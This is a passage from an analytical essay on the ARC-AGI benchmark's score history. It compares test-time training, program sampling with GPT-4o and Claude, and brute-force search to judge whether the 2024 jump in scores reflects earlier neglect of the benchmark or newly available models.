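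The effect grows slowly after that. One team could have made about 500 entries over the whole contest, given the lower cap of three a day from early July. The best of 500 would be about six points above the average. The two-point variation is an assumption, but it suggests that the effect is probably several points, not 20. Earlier records were also the best of many attempts, so only the difference in this effect between the two periods matters.

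A separate risk is that teams use the scores they get back to tune their entries to the hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues estimate that teams have received about 10,000 scores. That may well be too low, since teams submitted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, unless many of those failed before they were scored. But a team learns mostly from its own entries, because it can't see what its rivals changed.

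Running an old program on fresh tasks is a natural way to check for tuning to the private set. ARC Prize reported in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that the 2020 winner scored 17% on the new semi-private set, compared with 20.6% on the private set. Tuning would produce a drop like this, but the difference of almost four points is within sampling error, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. The same program scored 39% on the public evaluation set, so a score on published tasks can be a far worse guide to performance on new tasks than a score on a hidden set that has been reused.

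This check is weak evidence about the 2024 programs, whose developers had many more scores to learn from. The ARChitects are better evidence, because they had at most five months of scores and finished two points behind a team that had been competing since at least 2023. If years of feedback on the same tasks had helped a lot, the ARChitects should have finished further behind.

The score clearly rose faster in 2024, even after generous deductions. Subtracting seven points for running time and six for lucky or tuned entries leaves a gain of about eight points in five months, or 20 points a year. That is five times the earlier rate, which has had no such deductions. The most sceptical calculation makes the same deductions and measures the gain from January 2024, and it still gives two and a half times the earlier rate.

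### What forecasters expected

At the pace of the slow years, the record would have taken another 13 years to reach the 85% target. Knoop was more optimistic even before the contest opened. He told Sequoia Capital's hosts that he had expected the grand prize to take at least three or four years. A win in four years would have required gains of about 13 points a year, more than three times the old pace, though his estimate was a minimum and didn't imply a specific rate.

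Two forecasting websites also asked about ARC, but their forecasts don't help much in judging how surprising the rise was. The first, Good Judgment Open, posted the question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) three days after the launch and attracted 45 forecasters. When the question closed, they put a 94% chance on a winning score of at least 55% but less than 70%, and only 2% on the range from 40% to 55%. The lower range was correct, because MindsAI kept its code private and first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. The forecasters could presumably see MindsAI's score on the leaderboard by then, so they misjudged who would win the prize rather than how high the top score would be.

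The second, a Metaculus question titled *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, had a median answer of July 2026, but the page shows only four forecasters. It resolved on 20 December 2024, the day ARC Prize published its test of OpenAI's o3. That test ran outside the contest and its computing limits.

Knoop's second forecast was the most accurate. Within three weeks of the launch, when the record was 39%, he thought it quite likely that somebody would pass 50% by mid-November and said he would be surprised to see 85%. Both predictions were right. He reasoned that the ideas needed for 50% already existed and that combining them would probably be enough, "without a lot of new innovation".

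He still held that view in the October talk, where he said scores had improved but "conceptual progress has been limited". This supports neglect as an explanation of the months just before the launch, when capable people could have picked up those ideas but mostly hadn't. It is weaker evidence about 2021, because one of the ideas Knoop had in mind was Cole's, which had only recently taken the record past 30%.

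## Where the winning methods came from

The technique that raised the record to 39% in June 2024 dates back to MindsAI's entry in the 2023 ARCathon. After the launch, other teams adopted it, usually with newer language models. A separate approach, in which commercial models wrote code, became public six days after the launch and later produced the best result on the side leaderboard. The dates of these methods, and of the models and training puzzles they relied on, help show how much of the rise in scores could have happened earlier.

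### Test-time training on one puzzle

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that its developers set during training. The weights normally stay fixed after that, and the model processes a puzzle's examples like any other text. In test-time training, a program adjusts the weights slightly for each puzzle before the model answers.

The simple puzzle from ARC Prize's guide can illustrate the steps that Cole and Osman describe. In it, one coloured cell spreads to fill a two-by-two grid. The three examples use the colours 1, 4 and 6, and the test input has an 8 in the bottom right corner.

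1. Hold out an example. The program hides the output of the pair with the 6 and treats that pair as the test. The pairs with the 1 and the 4 are now the examples of a smaller practice puzzle, and the program knows its answer, four 6s. Holding out each of the other pairs gives two more practice puzzles.
2. Make variants. The program rotates every grid by a quarter turn, so that the 1 moves from the top left corner to the top right, or it swaps colours, so that every 1 becomes a 7. It can also shuffle the examples. None of this changes the rule. A square has eight rotations and reflections, and there are more than three million ways to reassign ten colours, so three examples yield as many practice puzzles as there is time for.
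3. Retrain briefly. The model predicts the hidden output of each practice puzzle, and the program adjusts the weights to make the correct output more likely.
4. Predict. The retrained model answers several rotated and recoloured versions of the real test. In one of them the 8 is in the bottom left corner, in another the top left.
5. Undo the variants. The program rotates each answer back and restores its colours, so that all the answers are comparable.
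6. Vote. If five of eight answers are four 8s and the other three each contain a different mistake, four 8s becomes the first attempt. The runner-up becomes the second.

Voting helps because there are many ways to get a grid wrong, so a model that is right less than half the time can still produce the correct grid more often than any particular wrong one.

Cole and Osman give two reasons why retraining helps. First, a model may settle on the wrong rule, such as picking the thinnest line in a grid when the puzzle calls for the line that crosses no other. Practising on a puzzle where that rule fails steers the model away from it. Second, a model may find the right rule but still get a cell or two wrong, which gets no credit under ARC's scoring. Practising on the same puzzle makes the model more precise.

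### How much the retraining added

Cole and Osman tested their system on the private set with and without these steps. They used three sizes of LongT5, an open language model that Google researchers had published in December 2021. They had enough computing power to train only the middle size, "base", on all their practice material, and trained the other two on about a tenth of it.

| LongT5 model | Practice material | No extra steps | With voting | With retraining and voting |
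|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | All | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small | About a tenth | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large | About a tenth | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Voting raised the base model's score from 5% to 13%, and retraining tripled that to 39%. The 26-point gain from retraining is far too large to be chance, even on 100 tasks. The large model scored higher than the base model before retraining but 13 points lower after it. Cole and Osman think that long practice on ARC-like puzzles teaches a model the basics of the format, such as checking a rule against every example, so that retraining can deal with what is new. Size still mattered, since the large model scored more than twice as much as the small one with the same practice.

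Cole and Osman say they ran these tests within two hours on one P100. If so, the program that scored 39% did not need the 12 hours that the 2024 contest allowed, and the longer limit is a poor explanation for the jump to 39% in June. Their 39% matches the June score, but they don't say whether both come from the same run. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Mitchell attributed most of the rise from 34% to 43% to heavier computing, both in the training beforehand and on each puzzle. Cole and Osman credit the gains beyond 39% to further optimisation and longer training on ARC puzzles. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from computing used for training before entry, which the contest did not limit.

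Cole and Osman do not explain why their final score of 58% is higher than the official 55.5%. The most likely reason is that the 58% came from a run that finished after the deadline, because the ARChitects also had a late run. *The LLM ARChitect* reports a score of 56.5% from a run that ended too late to count.

The basic idea, test-time training, came from outside ARC. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) traces it to 2020 work by Yu Sun and colleagues, who used it to help image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures, and credits Cole with first suggesting it for ARC. Cole and Osman described their approach in a 2023 article for Lab42, so anyone following the ARCathon closely could have started copying it before the prize existed.

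### What the ARChitects changed

The ARChitects were Franzen and Disselhoff, of the University of Mainz, and Hartmann, who worked for the cloud-computing company Lambda. They used the same retraining idea but rebuilt much of the system around it.

Language models read text in chunks called tokens and often merge neighbouring digits into one token, which makes it harder to tell the cells of a grid apart. The ARChitects cut their model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 at most, and represented each cell as a separate token. They also replaced random sampling of answers with a systematic search. The program builds a grid cell by cell and abandons it as soon as the model's probability for the sequence so far falls below a threshold, such as 10%. This finds every answer with a probability above the threshold, without generating the same one repeatedly.

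To choose among the candidates, the program shows the model each one in several rotated and recoloured versions and multiplies the probabilities:

score(*s*) = *P*₁(*s*) × *P*₂(*s*) × … × *P*ₘ(*s*)

Here *P*ⱼ(*s*) is the probability that the model gives to candidate *s* in version *j*. A correct answer should be plausible in every version, so a very low probability in one version counts heavily against a candidate. Suppose one candidate gets 0.6, 0.5 and 0.02 in three versions, and another gets 0.3 in each. The products are 0.006 and 0.027, so the second candidate wins, although the first had the higher probability in two of the three versions.

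Franzen and colleagues justify this with a known result that they take from Geoffrey Hinton's work of around 2000. If *P* is the true distribution of answers and *P̄* is the geometric mean of the model's *m* estimates, rescaled to add up to 1, then

KL(*P*‖*P̄*) = average of KL(*P*‖*P*ⱼ) + log *Z*

KL is a standard measure of how far an estimate is from the truth, and *Z* is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling. *Z* is never more than 1, so log *Z* is zero or negative, and the combined estimate is at least as close to the truth as the single estimates are on average. Combining the versions helps more when they disagree more.

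The ARChitects saved time by retraining on the hidden puzzles together instead of one at a time. They also used the pair of T4 processors that Kaggle offered as an alternative to the P100, and gave half of the puzzles to each. The retraining took about five hours and 20 minutes. Retraining separately for each puzzle scored slightly higher but was too slow to be worth it.

They scored their official 53.5% with Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, an eight-billion-weight model that Nvidia released in August 2024. They don't say when they began, but the version that won first prize can't be older than that release. They also tried several other models and found that larger, more modern ones did substantially better. With later improvements, the method solved 71.6% of the public evaluation set at about two cents per task.

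### The MIT and Cornell groups

Two university groups published papers in November 2024 and shared their work with each other. ARC Prize gave them its two largest paper awards, $50,000 and $20,000.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at MIT studied the retraining step by itself in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). They kept the main model fixed and trained a new small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each puzzle, using at most 250 practice puzzles. Retraining and voting raised the score of their version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation tasks.

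The group tested a smaller model on 80 of those tasks, removing one part of the method at a time. Without the rotated and recoloured variants, the model solved 55% fewer tasks. It solved 38% fewer when trained on single input–output pairs instead of small puzzles with an example held out, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter. The variants therefore mattered most, and making them requires only code that rotates and recolours a grid.

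Cole and Osman regard this work as a replication of their own. It was valuable because it made the method public in detail, with code, when MindsAI had released only descriptions.

The Cornell group worked with researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Basis and Autodesk. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of the same Llama model. One learned to write a Python program for the rule, which they call induction, and the other learned to draw the answer grid directly, which they call transduction. Each copy missed most of the puzzles that the other solved. A program can be tested on a puzzle's examples, so the combined system used a program if it found one that fitted them all, and otherwise used the drawn grid.

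On the public evaluation set, the copy that wrote programs scored 38% with 20,000 tries per puzzle. The copy that drew grids scored 43% with test-time training and a check across variants, and 29% without either. Together, the two copies reached 56.75%. Akyürek and colleagues then applied their own retraining to the Cornell models and got 61.9%, slightly above the 60.2% that people average with two attempts. The joint system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

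Chollet and colleagues concluded that an entry had to combine drawing grids with writing programs to compete for the top score, since the best entries using only one of these approaches reached about 40%. That seems too strong, because the ARChitects describe a model that only draws grids, and Berman's system only writes programs, yet both passed 50% on hidden tasks.

The Cornell group's training puzzles give the clearest measurement of what better commercial models contributed. The group wrote 160 programs by hand, each of which solved one training task and generated new grids for it. GPT-4 then described variations in words, and GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, turned the descriptions into code. With material from other sources, this produced 400,000 puzzles. In an earlier test with 100,000 puzzles, Li and colleagues got a combined score of 26.5% when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and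 19.5% when GPT-4o mini did. Writing more programs by hand soon stopped helping, but generating more puzzles from them continued to help. We would expect this if progress had been limited by the available tools, because extra labour in 2021 could not have produced a model like GPT-4.

The full Cornell system needed too much computing for the contest. A version without retraining and with fewer than 400 programs per puzzle scored 19% on the private set and 36.5% on the public one. Under the contest's limits, even a strong university group's system with most of the right parts could score less than the 2020 winner. Much of the ARChitects' achievement was therefore the engineering that let them run an eight-billion-weight model within 12 hours.

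Neither group gives a starting date. The MIT group used a Llama 3 model that came out in April 2024, so the group could have begun before the launch. The Cornell group used models released in July and named Greenblatt's post of 17 June as one of the two works it built on most directly, so it must have done most of this work after the launch. But two of its members, Simon Alford and Yewen Pu, had each co-written research on ARC by 2022, so the prize probably changed the timing and scale of their work more than their interest in the puzzles.

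### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, asked GPT-4o for about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle instead of retraining it. Each program was meant to carry out the puzzle's rule. He showed the model the puzzle as an image and as text, along with worked examples of how to reason about such puzzles.

Greenblatt then tested the programs on the puzzle's own examples. For the two-by-two puzzle, a program that painted every cell with colour 1 would pass the first example and fail the other two, while a program that found the one colour present and filled the grid with it would pass all three. He took the 12 programs that came closest, showed GPT-4o what each got wrong and asked for about 3,000 corrected versions. He then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced every example.

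Greenblatt's first prompt scored 25% with 1,024 programs per puzzle, and better prompts raised this to 30%. More programs raised it to 37%, and the correction step raised it to 50%. He estimated that the first prompt would have needed 1.5 million programs to reach 50% without corrections, so better prompts and the correction step cut the number of programs he needed by a factor of almost 200. He did all of this in about six days.

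Greenblatt had started a few days before Patel recorded the interview with Chollet and Knoop. Patel had mentioned ARC to Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Shlegeris suggested that language models could surely beat the record. The work therefore began before the launch, but because of the publicity being prepared for it. A podcaster's question led one researcher to produce one of the year's main methods in a week, so capable people had clearly been working on other problems.

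Greenblatt compared his 50% with the record of 34%, but the record was for the private set, and he had tested on 100 public evaluation tasks with three guesses each. Readers pointed out that the program behind the record scored 52% on the public set. Greenblatt replied that he would not have claimed a record if he had known this, and he added a correction to the post.

When ARC Prize tested a smaller version of Greenblatt's system, with 2,048 programs per puzzle, it scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. His claim to a record was premature, but his method did as well on unpublished tasks as on public ones, whereas the 2020 winner's score fell by more than half between the same two sets.

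Mitchell had a different objection, that so much computing and hand-built prompting violated the spirit of the challenge. She also doubted that the method did any abstraction. She compared it with chess computers, which examine huge numbers of moves because they lack a good player's grasp of the position. In his post, Greenblatt had already argued that choosing among 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o must pick up a good deal of the rule from the examples. He is right that the model narrows the search enormously, but Mitchell is also right that a person doesn't need thousands of tries. Greenblatt himself called the model's learning very weak.

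Their disagreement affects the claim that progress on ARC had stalled because AI lacked some essential ability. If Mitchell is right, scores rose without the advance in abstraction that Chollet thought the puzzles required, so the puzzles' difficulty would explain less of the stall.

Jeremy Berman built on Greenblatt's prompts but relied more on revision. His system asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, for a batch of programs, then used the best ones to prompt the next batch, for up to four generations. Some prompts combined several earlier programs, chosen so that each example was solved by at least one of them, to avoid losing a rare insight. In a trial on 60 training tasks, Berman compared four generations of 50 programs with one batch of 200. The four generations solved 45 tasks and the single batch solved 42, a difference too small to prove much.

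Berman's final system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set with at most 500 programs per puzzle, about a quarter as many as in Greenblatt's verified run. The same model scored 14% in ARC Prize's test when asked for answers directly. Berman's ten-point lead over Greenblatt may come as much from the newer model as from the generations of programs. Berman also tried GPT-4o, which often solved puzzles more efficiently than Claude, but he judged Claude better at reasoning and coding. He gives no overall score for GPT-4o.

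### A near tie between two very different budgets

The contest and ARC-AGI-Pub ended the year with almost the same top score.

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | – | – | 55.5% |
| The ARChitects | 71.6% (2025 version) | – | 53.5% |
| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | – |
| MIT and Cornell, jointly | 61.9% | 47.5% | – |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | – |
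| Cornell, reduced for the contest | 36.5% | – | 19% |

Entries to ARC-AGI-Pub could spend about 200 times as much on computing per task as contest entries. The limit was $10,000 for 500 tasks on ARC-AGI-Pub, or $20 per task, and $10 for 100 tasks in the contest, or about ten cents per task. The usual comparison, 1,000 to one, leaves out the difference in the number of tasks. At Greenblatt's rate of about three points per doubling, 200 times the computing should add about 23 points. The best contest teams made up for a disadvantage of roughly that size with better methods.

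The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of 100 tasks, so the true gap could be more than ten points in either direction. The dollar limits also leave out computing used before the test. The ARChitects first trained their model on a far more powerful processor than Kaggle's, and MindsAI used computing that Google donates to researchers. Berman had only "a few thousand dollars" of credit for experiments, which left little room for tuning.

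Even so, ARC-AGI-Pub entrants could use the strongest models on sale and did not pull ahead. If progress had been slow mainly because the best general-purpose models weren't available yet, entrants with access to them should have won easily. The MIT and Cornell system used retraining, like the ARChitects' program, and was allowed far more computing, but it scored six points lower. The details of the method seem to have mattered more than the amount of computing, and a larger group of capable people can improve those details.

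Models may still have mattered despite the tie, because contestants made up for weaker models by retraining them for each puzzle. Most ARC-AGI-Pub entrants used stronger models that they could only prompt, since retraining requires access to a model's weights and the companies that made those models kept the weights private.

### Which ingredients existed before the launch

| Ingredient | Available from | Who used it |
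|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | 2020 | MindsAI, the ARChitects, MIT, Cornell |
| LoRA adapters | 2021 | The ARChitects, MIT |
| LongT5 | December 2021 | MindsAI |
| ConceptARC, 176 extra puzzles | 2023 | MindsAI, the ARChitects |
| Re-ARC, a puzzle generator | April 2024 | MindsAI, the ARChitects, Cornell |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | MIT |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Greenblatt |
| *Launch of ARC Prize 2024* | *11 June 2024* | |
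| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Berman |
| Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Cornell |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | August 2024 | The ARChitects |

MindsAI's part of the table is the best evidence for neglect. The highest score of the year came from a 2021 family of models and a 2020 technique, which somebody could have combined in 2022. One small team did combine them by 2023 and used the result to share first place in a contest, but apparently nobody else got far with the idea until the prize made it famous. Within five months of the prize's launch, at least four other groups had test-time training working on ARC.

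Re-ARC is also evidence that researchers had neglected ARC. Hodel wrote a program for each of the 400 training tasks that could produce unlimited new examples of it, and these made up about 80% of the training examples for the ARChitects' model, which scored 53.5%. Somebody could have done this work in 2020, because it took patience and a good understanding of the puzzles but no technology from 2024.

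The case is weaker for the first two years. ARC grids have up to 900 cells, so a puzzle with three examples can run to more than 6,000 tokens, and Google had trained the original T5 models on passages of about 500 tokens. Cole and Osman chose LongT5 because it could handle the larger puzzles. Before December 2021, their method would have lacked a suitable model. They also trained on collections of text and code from 2023, some of it written by GPT-4, and found that the code in particular raised the score. They don't say what the system would have scored without this material, so a version built in early 2022 might have scored well below 39%.

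Every other leading system depended on a model less than a year old. The Cornell group tried four open models of similar size, and the newest, Llama 3.1, did best in early tests. The ARChitects also found that newer models did better. At MIT, models with one billion and three billion weights scored the same after retraining, which suggests that the choice of model matters less, but both came from the same 2024 family, so the result doesn't show whether an older model would have done as well. The missing experiment is to run the ARChitects' program on an open model from 2022 or 2023. If it still scored close to 50%, a lack of research effort would explain most of the slow progress in the later years. If it fell to 35%, most of the improvement would be due to the new models.

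Greenblatt's method used prompts of about 30,000 tokens that included images. No OpenAI model on general sale could handle such prompts before GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Someone could have tried the method then, about seven months before he did, at a higher price. The lack of a suitable model therefore explains most of the delay, and neglect explains only the last few months.

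## What older methods could already have scored

The 2020 contestants had no useful language model. They relied mainly on program search, which needs only an ordinary processor and a lot of hand-written code. Any points that later teams gained by working longer on this method could have been scored in 2020, so program search gives the most direct evidence that ARC was neglected.

### How the 2020 winner worked

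Brute-force program search tries every short combination of a fixed list of operations. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as icecuber, wrote 42 grid operations, such as cropping, filling in the inside of an object and erasing a colour. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, count 142 by including variants, such as a separate operation for erasing each of the ten colours.

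The program applies all 142 operations to a puzzle's inputs, including the test input, and stores the resulting grids. It then applies the operations again to those grids, building chains of up to four operations. If a chain turns every example input into the right output, its result for the test input becomes a candidate answer.

One operation solves the two-by-two puzzle from ARC Prize's guide. The operation, which Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted from icecuber, gives each background cell the colour of its nearest coloured neighbour. It turns the grid with a single 1 into four 1s and gets the other two examples right, so the answer for the test is four 8s. Rotating the grid first leads to the same result, and icecuber saves time by detecting grids it has already stored.

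When no chain fits the examples exactly, the program stacks several stored grids, choosing those that best match the remaining cells. It ranks the candidates by simplicity and submits three, the number of guesses allowed in 2020.

In an account that Barbadillo quotes in the contest notes *State of the art*, Wind describes writing solutions to 100 public evaluation tasks by hand to find out which operations were missing. A very simple late change, running the search again on copies of each puzzle flipped along a diagonal, raised the private score from 17 to 21 tasks. That was more than Wind gained from all the work needed to search four operations deep instead of three.

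The hand-coded tasks probably explain much of the gap between icecuber's 39% on the public evaluation set and its 20.6% on the private one. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran the program, it solved 160 of the 400 public tasks. If those included all 100 that Wind had coded by hand, it solved 60 of the other 300, or 20%, which is close to its score on the private set.

### Why longer programs defeat the search

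With 142 operations, there are about 20,000 chains of two, 2.9 million chains of three and 407 million chains of four. Many of these chains lead to the same grids, so icecuber stores at most about ten million results per puzzle. A four-step search with 56 options at each step would produce about the same number. At that rate, a thousand times as much computing would allow fewer than two extra steps.

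Operations that combine two grids make the problem much worse, because they can take any pair of stored grids. A set of 142 grids has about 20,000 ordered pairs, and a set of 20,000 has 400 million. Wind noticed this growth and kept only operations on a single grid. The layering step at the end substituted for the two-grid operations and took less compute.

A longer list of operations also makes the search larger, since doubling the list multiplies the number of four-step chains by 16. A team from what is now the Lamarr Institute, a German research centre, came 28th in 2020 and found that the tasks were too varied for a small list, but that every added function enlarged the search.

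Some puzzles need programs far longer than the three or four steps that existing brute-force searches can manage. *MADIL* (2025) describes a system that guides its search by looking for the shortest description of a puzzle's grids. A brute-force search in the same language would have to go up to 46 steps deep to reach some of the system's solutions. Still, the system solved only half as many public evaluation tasks as icecuber did.

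ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that brute force could solve the whole benchmark without computing limits, and that this would not be very expensive for anyone with a datacentre. That seems doubtful for icecuber's list, since even a million times the computing would add only three or four steps. It is more plausible for a list so well designed that every puzzle has a short solution. But writing that list would be most of the work, and Barbadillo argues in the same notes that the intelligence would then be the developer's.

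### What more work on search achieved

The runner-up in 2020 also used program search, but with a different list of 50 operations and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising programs. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* gives the private scores as 21% for the winner, 19% for the runner-up and about 31% for the two combined, a figure Chollet supplied personally. The overlap was therefore at most about nine tasks. Each program failed many tasks that the other's operations could already handle, and writing more operations could have closed part of that gap in 2020.

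Academic groups mostly tried other approaches in the following years. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran several of these systems under the same rules, with three guesses per test grid.

| System | Method | Training tasks solved (of 400) | Public evaluation tasks solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber, 2020 | Brute-force search | 209 | 160 |
| ARGA, 2022 | Search over objects instead of whole grids | 49 | 10 |
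| GPT-4, 2023 | Prompted language model | 85 | 32 |
| DreamCoder, adapted for ARC | Search guided by a neural network | 70 | 18 |
| icecuber, GPT-4 and DreamCoder | Weighted vote | 228 | 161 |

The hand-coded tasks inflate Icecuber's public evaluation score, but Icecuber also solved more than twice as many training tasks as any other single system. Adding GPT-4 and DreamCoder to it solved only one more of the harder tasks. Icecuber also beat GPT-4 on ConceptARC's 480 test grids, which its designers made easier than Chollet's. It averaged 51% and GPT-4 averaged 19%, although GPT-4 had only a simple prompt. So in early 2023, extending a three-year-old search program would have been more likely to raise scores than prompting the best language model on sale.

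In 2024, ARC Prize disclosed that teams in the first contest, in 2020, had between them solved 49 private tasks, all using some form of brute-force search. On that basis, Chollet and colleagues wrote in their report on the 2024 contest that a score of 49% was "technically achievable" in 2020.

No actual program could have reliably achieved that score. With three guesses each, 913 teams could give up to 2,739 different answers to a single test grid, and a combined program would have had to pick three. Voting would help on tasks that many teams solved but fail on tasks that only one team solved, because the right answer would have a single vote. Such tasks are probably a large part of the difference between 31 and 49. Checking each program against the examples would remove many wrong answers but not all, since a wrong rule can fit three examples by accident. Running hundreds of programs would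 also have taken far more time than one entry was allowed.

Luck adds to the pooled count too. Suppose that each of 913 teams had a 1-in-500 chance of hitting on the right grid for some task, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them did so would be 84%. Real teams copied one another's code, so their chances weren't independent, but with that many entrants some of the 49 tasks could be flukes. Tuning is another possible source. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* criticises the 2020 contest for putting all 100 hidden tasks on the live leaderboard and keeping none back for the final ranking. (According to the same commentary, the organisers had been confident that nobody would solve even 20.)

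The pooled count is more reliable as evidence of difficulty. There were 51 tasks that none of the 913 teams solved even once.

A 2024 entry better shows what a single search program can do. Agnis Liukis, competing as "alijs", came third that year with a search-based program that scored 40%, almost twice icecuber's score and nearly six points above the record MindsAI had set with a language model in 2023. Liukis published the code but no paper, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from new operations, how much from a better search and how much from the longer time limit.

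The time limit doesn't seem to matter much for simpler search programs. In the notes for *Iteration 6. Ensemble with 2020 solution*, Barbadillo mentions a public notebook that scored 26% in three to four hours using only program search. That would have fit within the five-hour limit that ARC Prize gives for earlier rounds. Barbadillo's own language model, with test-time training, was scoring 5% at that point.

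Barbadillo eventually reached 40% as well, with an entry that also used the old search code. *Solution Summary* explains that one of the two guesses on each puzzle came from the language model and the other from the 2020 program, which ran on the main processor while the model used the graphics processor. Both entries that tied at 40% therefore drew partly on a kind of program that had existed for four years.

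### Small networks that might have run in 2020

Older machines may have been able to run other methods besides program search. In 2025 several researchers got good results from tiny neural networks that were never trained on ordinary text. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names three of them: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the Tiny Recursive Model, which was based on it, and CompressARC.

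The Tiny Recursive Model has seven million weights, about a thousandth as many as the model the ARChitects used to score 53.5%. It starts with a draft answer and a block of working numbers. The network updates the working numbers several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then uses them to revise the draft. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, which lets it correct mistakes in earlier drafts. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, probably on the public evaluation set, where scores have tended to be higher than on the private one.

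CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It starts with random weights and adjusts them to describe the puzzle's grids using as little information as possible. A network that has found the rule needs less information to describe the outputs, so shorter descriptions tend to go with correct answers. CompressARC scored 20% on the public evaluation set and took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card from 2023. ARC Prize (2025) gives a range of 20–34%, and the higher figure probably refers to the easier training tasks.

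Chollet and colleagues attribute the success of these systems to repeated refinement and note that all the training that matters for a given task happens at test time. If they are right, the small networks depend on much the same test-time training as MindsAI's program, but without a language model.

A 2020 machine could have run CompressARC, but not fast enough to finish within the contest's time limit. One hundred puzzles at 20 minutes each take 33 hours on the RTX 4070. The P100 has roughly a third of that card's nominal speed, so it would need about 100 hours. In the five hours allowed in the earlier rounds, it would have finished about five puzzles and, at a 20% success rate, solved one. Outside the contest, a researcher could have run all 400 public evaluation tasks on a single P100 in less than three weeks.

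The Tiny Recursive Model is harder to judge. Its seven million weights take up only 28 megabytes, a tiny part of the P100's memory, but training takes much more computation than one would expect from its size because of the repeated cycles. Training might have taken weeks on 2020 hardware, which would have been slow but possible for a university group.

These networks weaken the claim that progress on ARC required large language models. They are weaker evidence that researchers neglected ARC, because someone still had to invent them. None of the 1,430 teams in the 2024 contest reached the top places with a similar method, and the successful versions appeared only the following year. A method that looks simple in hindsight could have taken just as long to find if the prize had opened in 2021.

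### How much of the 2024 rise was within reach

The record rose by 21.2 points during the 2024 contest, from 34.3% to 55.5%. If search could have scored between 40% and 49% before the launch, then older methods could have achieved 5.7 to 14.7 of those points, or between about a quarter and two thirds of the rise.

The table also gives shares of the whole rise since 2020, from icecuber's 20.6% to 55.5%, because the explanation for the slow years should cover that full period.

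| What search could have scored | Share of the 2024 rise | Share of the rise since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 31%, top two entries of 2020 combined | none | 30% |
| 38%, Liukis with less running time | 17% | 50% |
| 40%, Liukis | 27% | 56% |
| 49%, all teams of 2020 pooled | 69% | 81% |

The 38% in the second row is a rough correction for the longer running time allowed in 2024. For a search that grows like icecuber's, even six times the running time adds less than half a step, and Wind gained fewer than four tasks from a full extra step. The longer limit therefore added perhaps two points for a program of this kind, much less than it may have added for MindsAI. Liukis's program may respond differently to extra time, so the true correction could be larger.

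These figures hold only if a programmer in 2021 would have thought of the same operations as Liukis did in 2024. By then Liukis could study four years of published solutions, including Hodel's library. Writing those solutions took labour rather than new technology, but one newcomer could not have written them all in a few months.

The 40% is also uncertain because the test is small. Liukis's program and MindsAI's 2023 program work so differently that they probably solved different tasks. If Liukis's program solved 16 tasks that MindsAI's missed, and MindsAI's solved 10 that Liukis's missed, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores would run from about −4 to 16 points. The two 2020 figures, 31% and 49%, are slightly too high for this comparison because they were scored with three guesses allowed, while the 2024 contest allowed two.

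The most realistic estimate is that older methods could have achieved roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 2024 rise, which is close to the lower end of the range. Reaching the upper end would have required a way to choose between the answers of hundreds of programs, which nobody had. Search could have achieved about half of the total rise since 2020, which supports the neglect explanation much more strongly.

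### Flawed puzzles or unfinished work

The organisers see the 49% as evidence of a flaw in the test. They concluded that a large fraction of the tasks could be solved by brute-force search and so were of little use for measuring general intelligence. In their terms, such search demonstrates skill but not intelligence. They later removed or redesigned these tasks for ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) treats the same results more favourably, calling the early search programs proof that part of ARC was tractable and a reminder that search can make up for weak learned knowledge.

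The organisers are probably right about what the tasks measure, and Icecuber's mistakes support their view. It solved only 23% of the ConceptARC grids that involved copying an object, and its answer to one of them showed no sign of the concept of a copy. One person who failed the same puzzle had copied the object correctly but wrongly deleted the original.

Tasks open to brute force counted for as many points as any others, so this flaw in the test can't explain why the record stayed low and, if anything, makes it harder to explain. The organisers blamed the stall on a lack of progress towards general intelligence, but by their own count almost half of the tasks did not require it. At least part of the gap between the 2023 record and 49% was due to unfinished engineering.

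People had reasons to leave that work unfinished. Wind wrote of the winning program, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI", and Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, who created ConceptARC, doubted that even a much longer list of operations would come close to human performance. Anyone who shared these views had little more than a modest prize to gain from another year of writing grid operations. Capable people knew about a method that could still improve, but neglected it because they considered it a dead end.

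They had a point, since four more years of work and a longer time limit raised the score from search only to 40%. MindsAI and the ARChitects both passed 50% by retraining language models, and no entry that relied on search over hand-written operations came close to their scores.

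## Commercial models on the same puzzles

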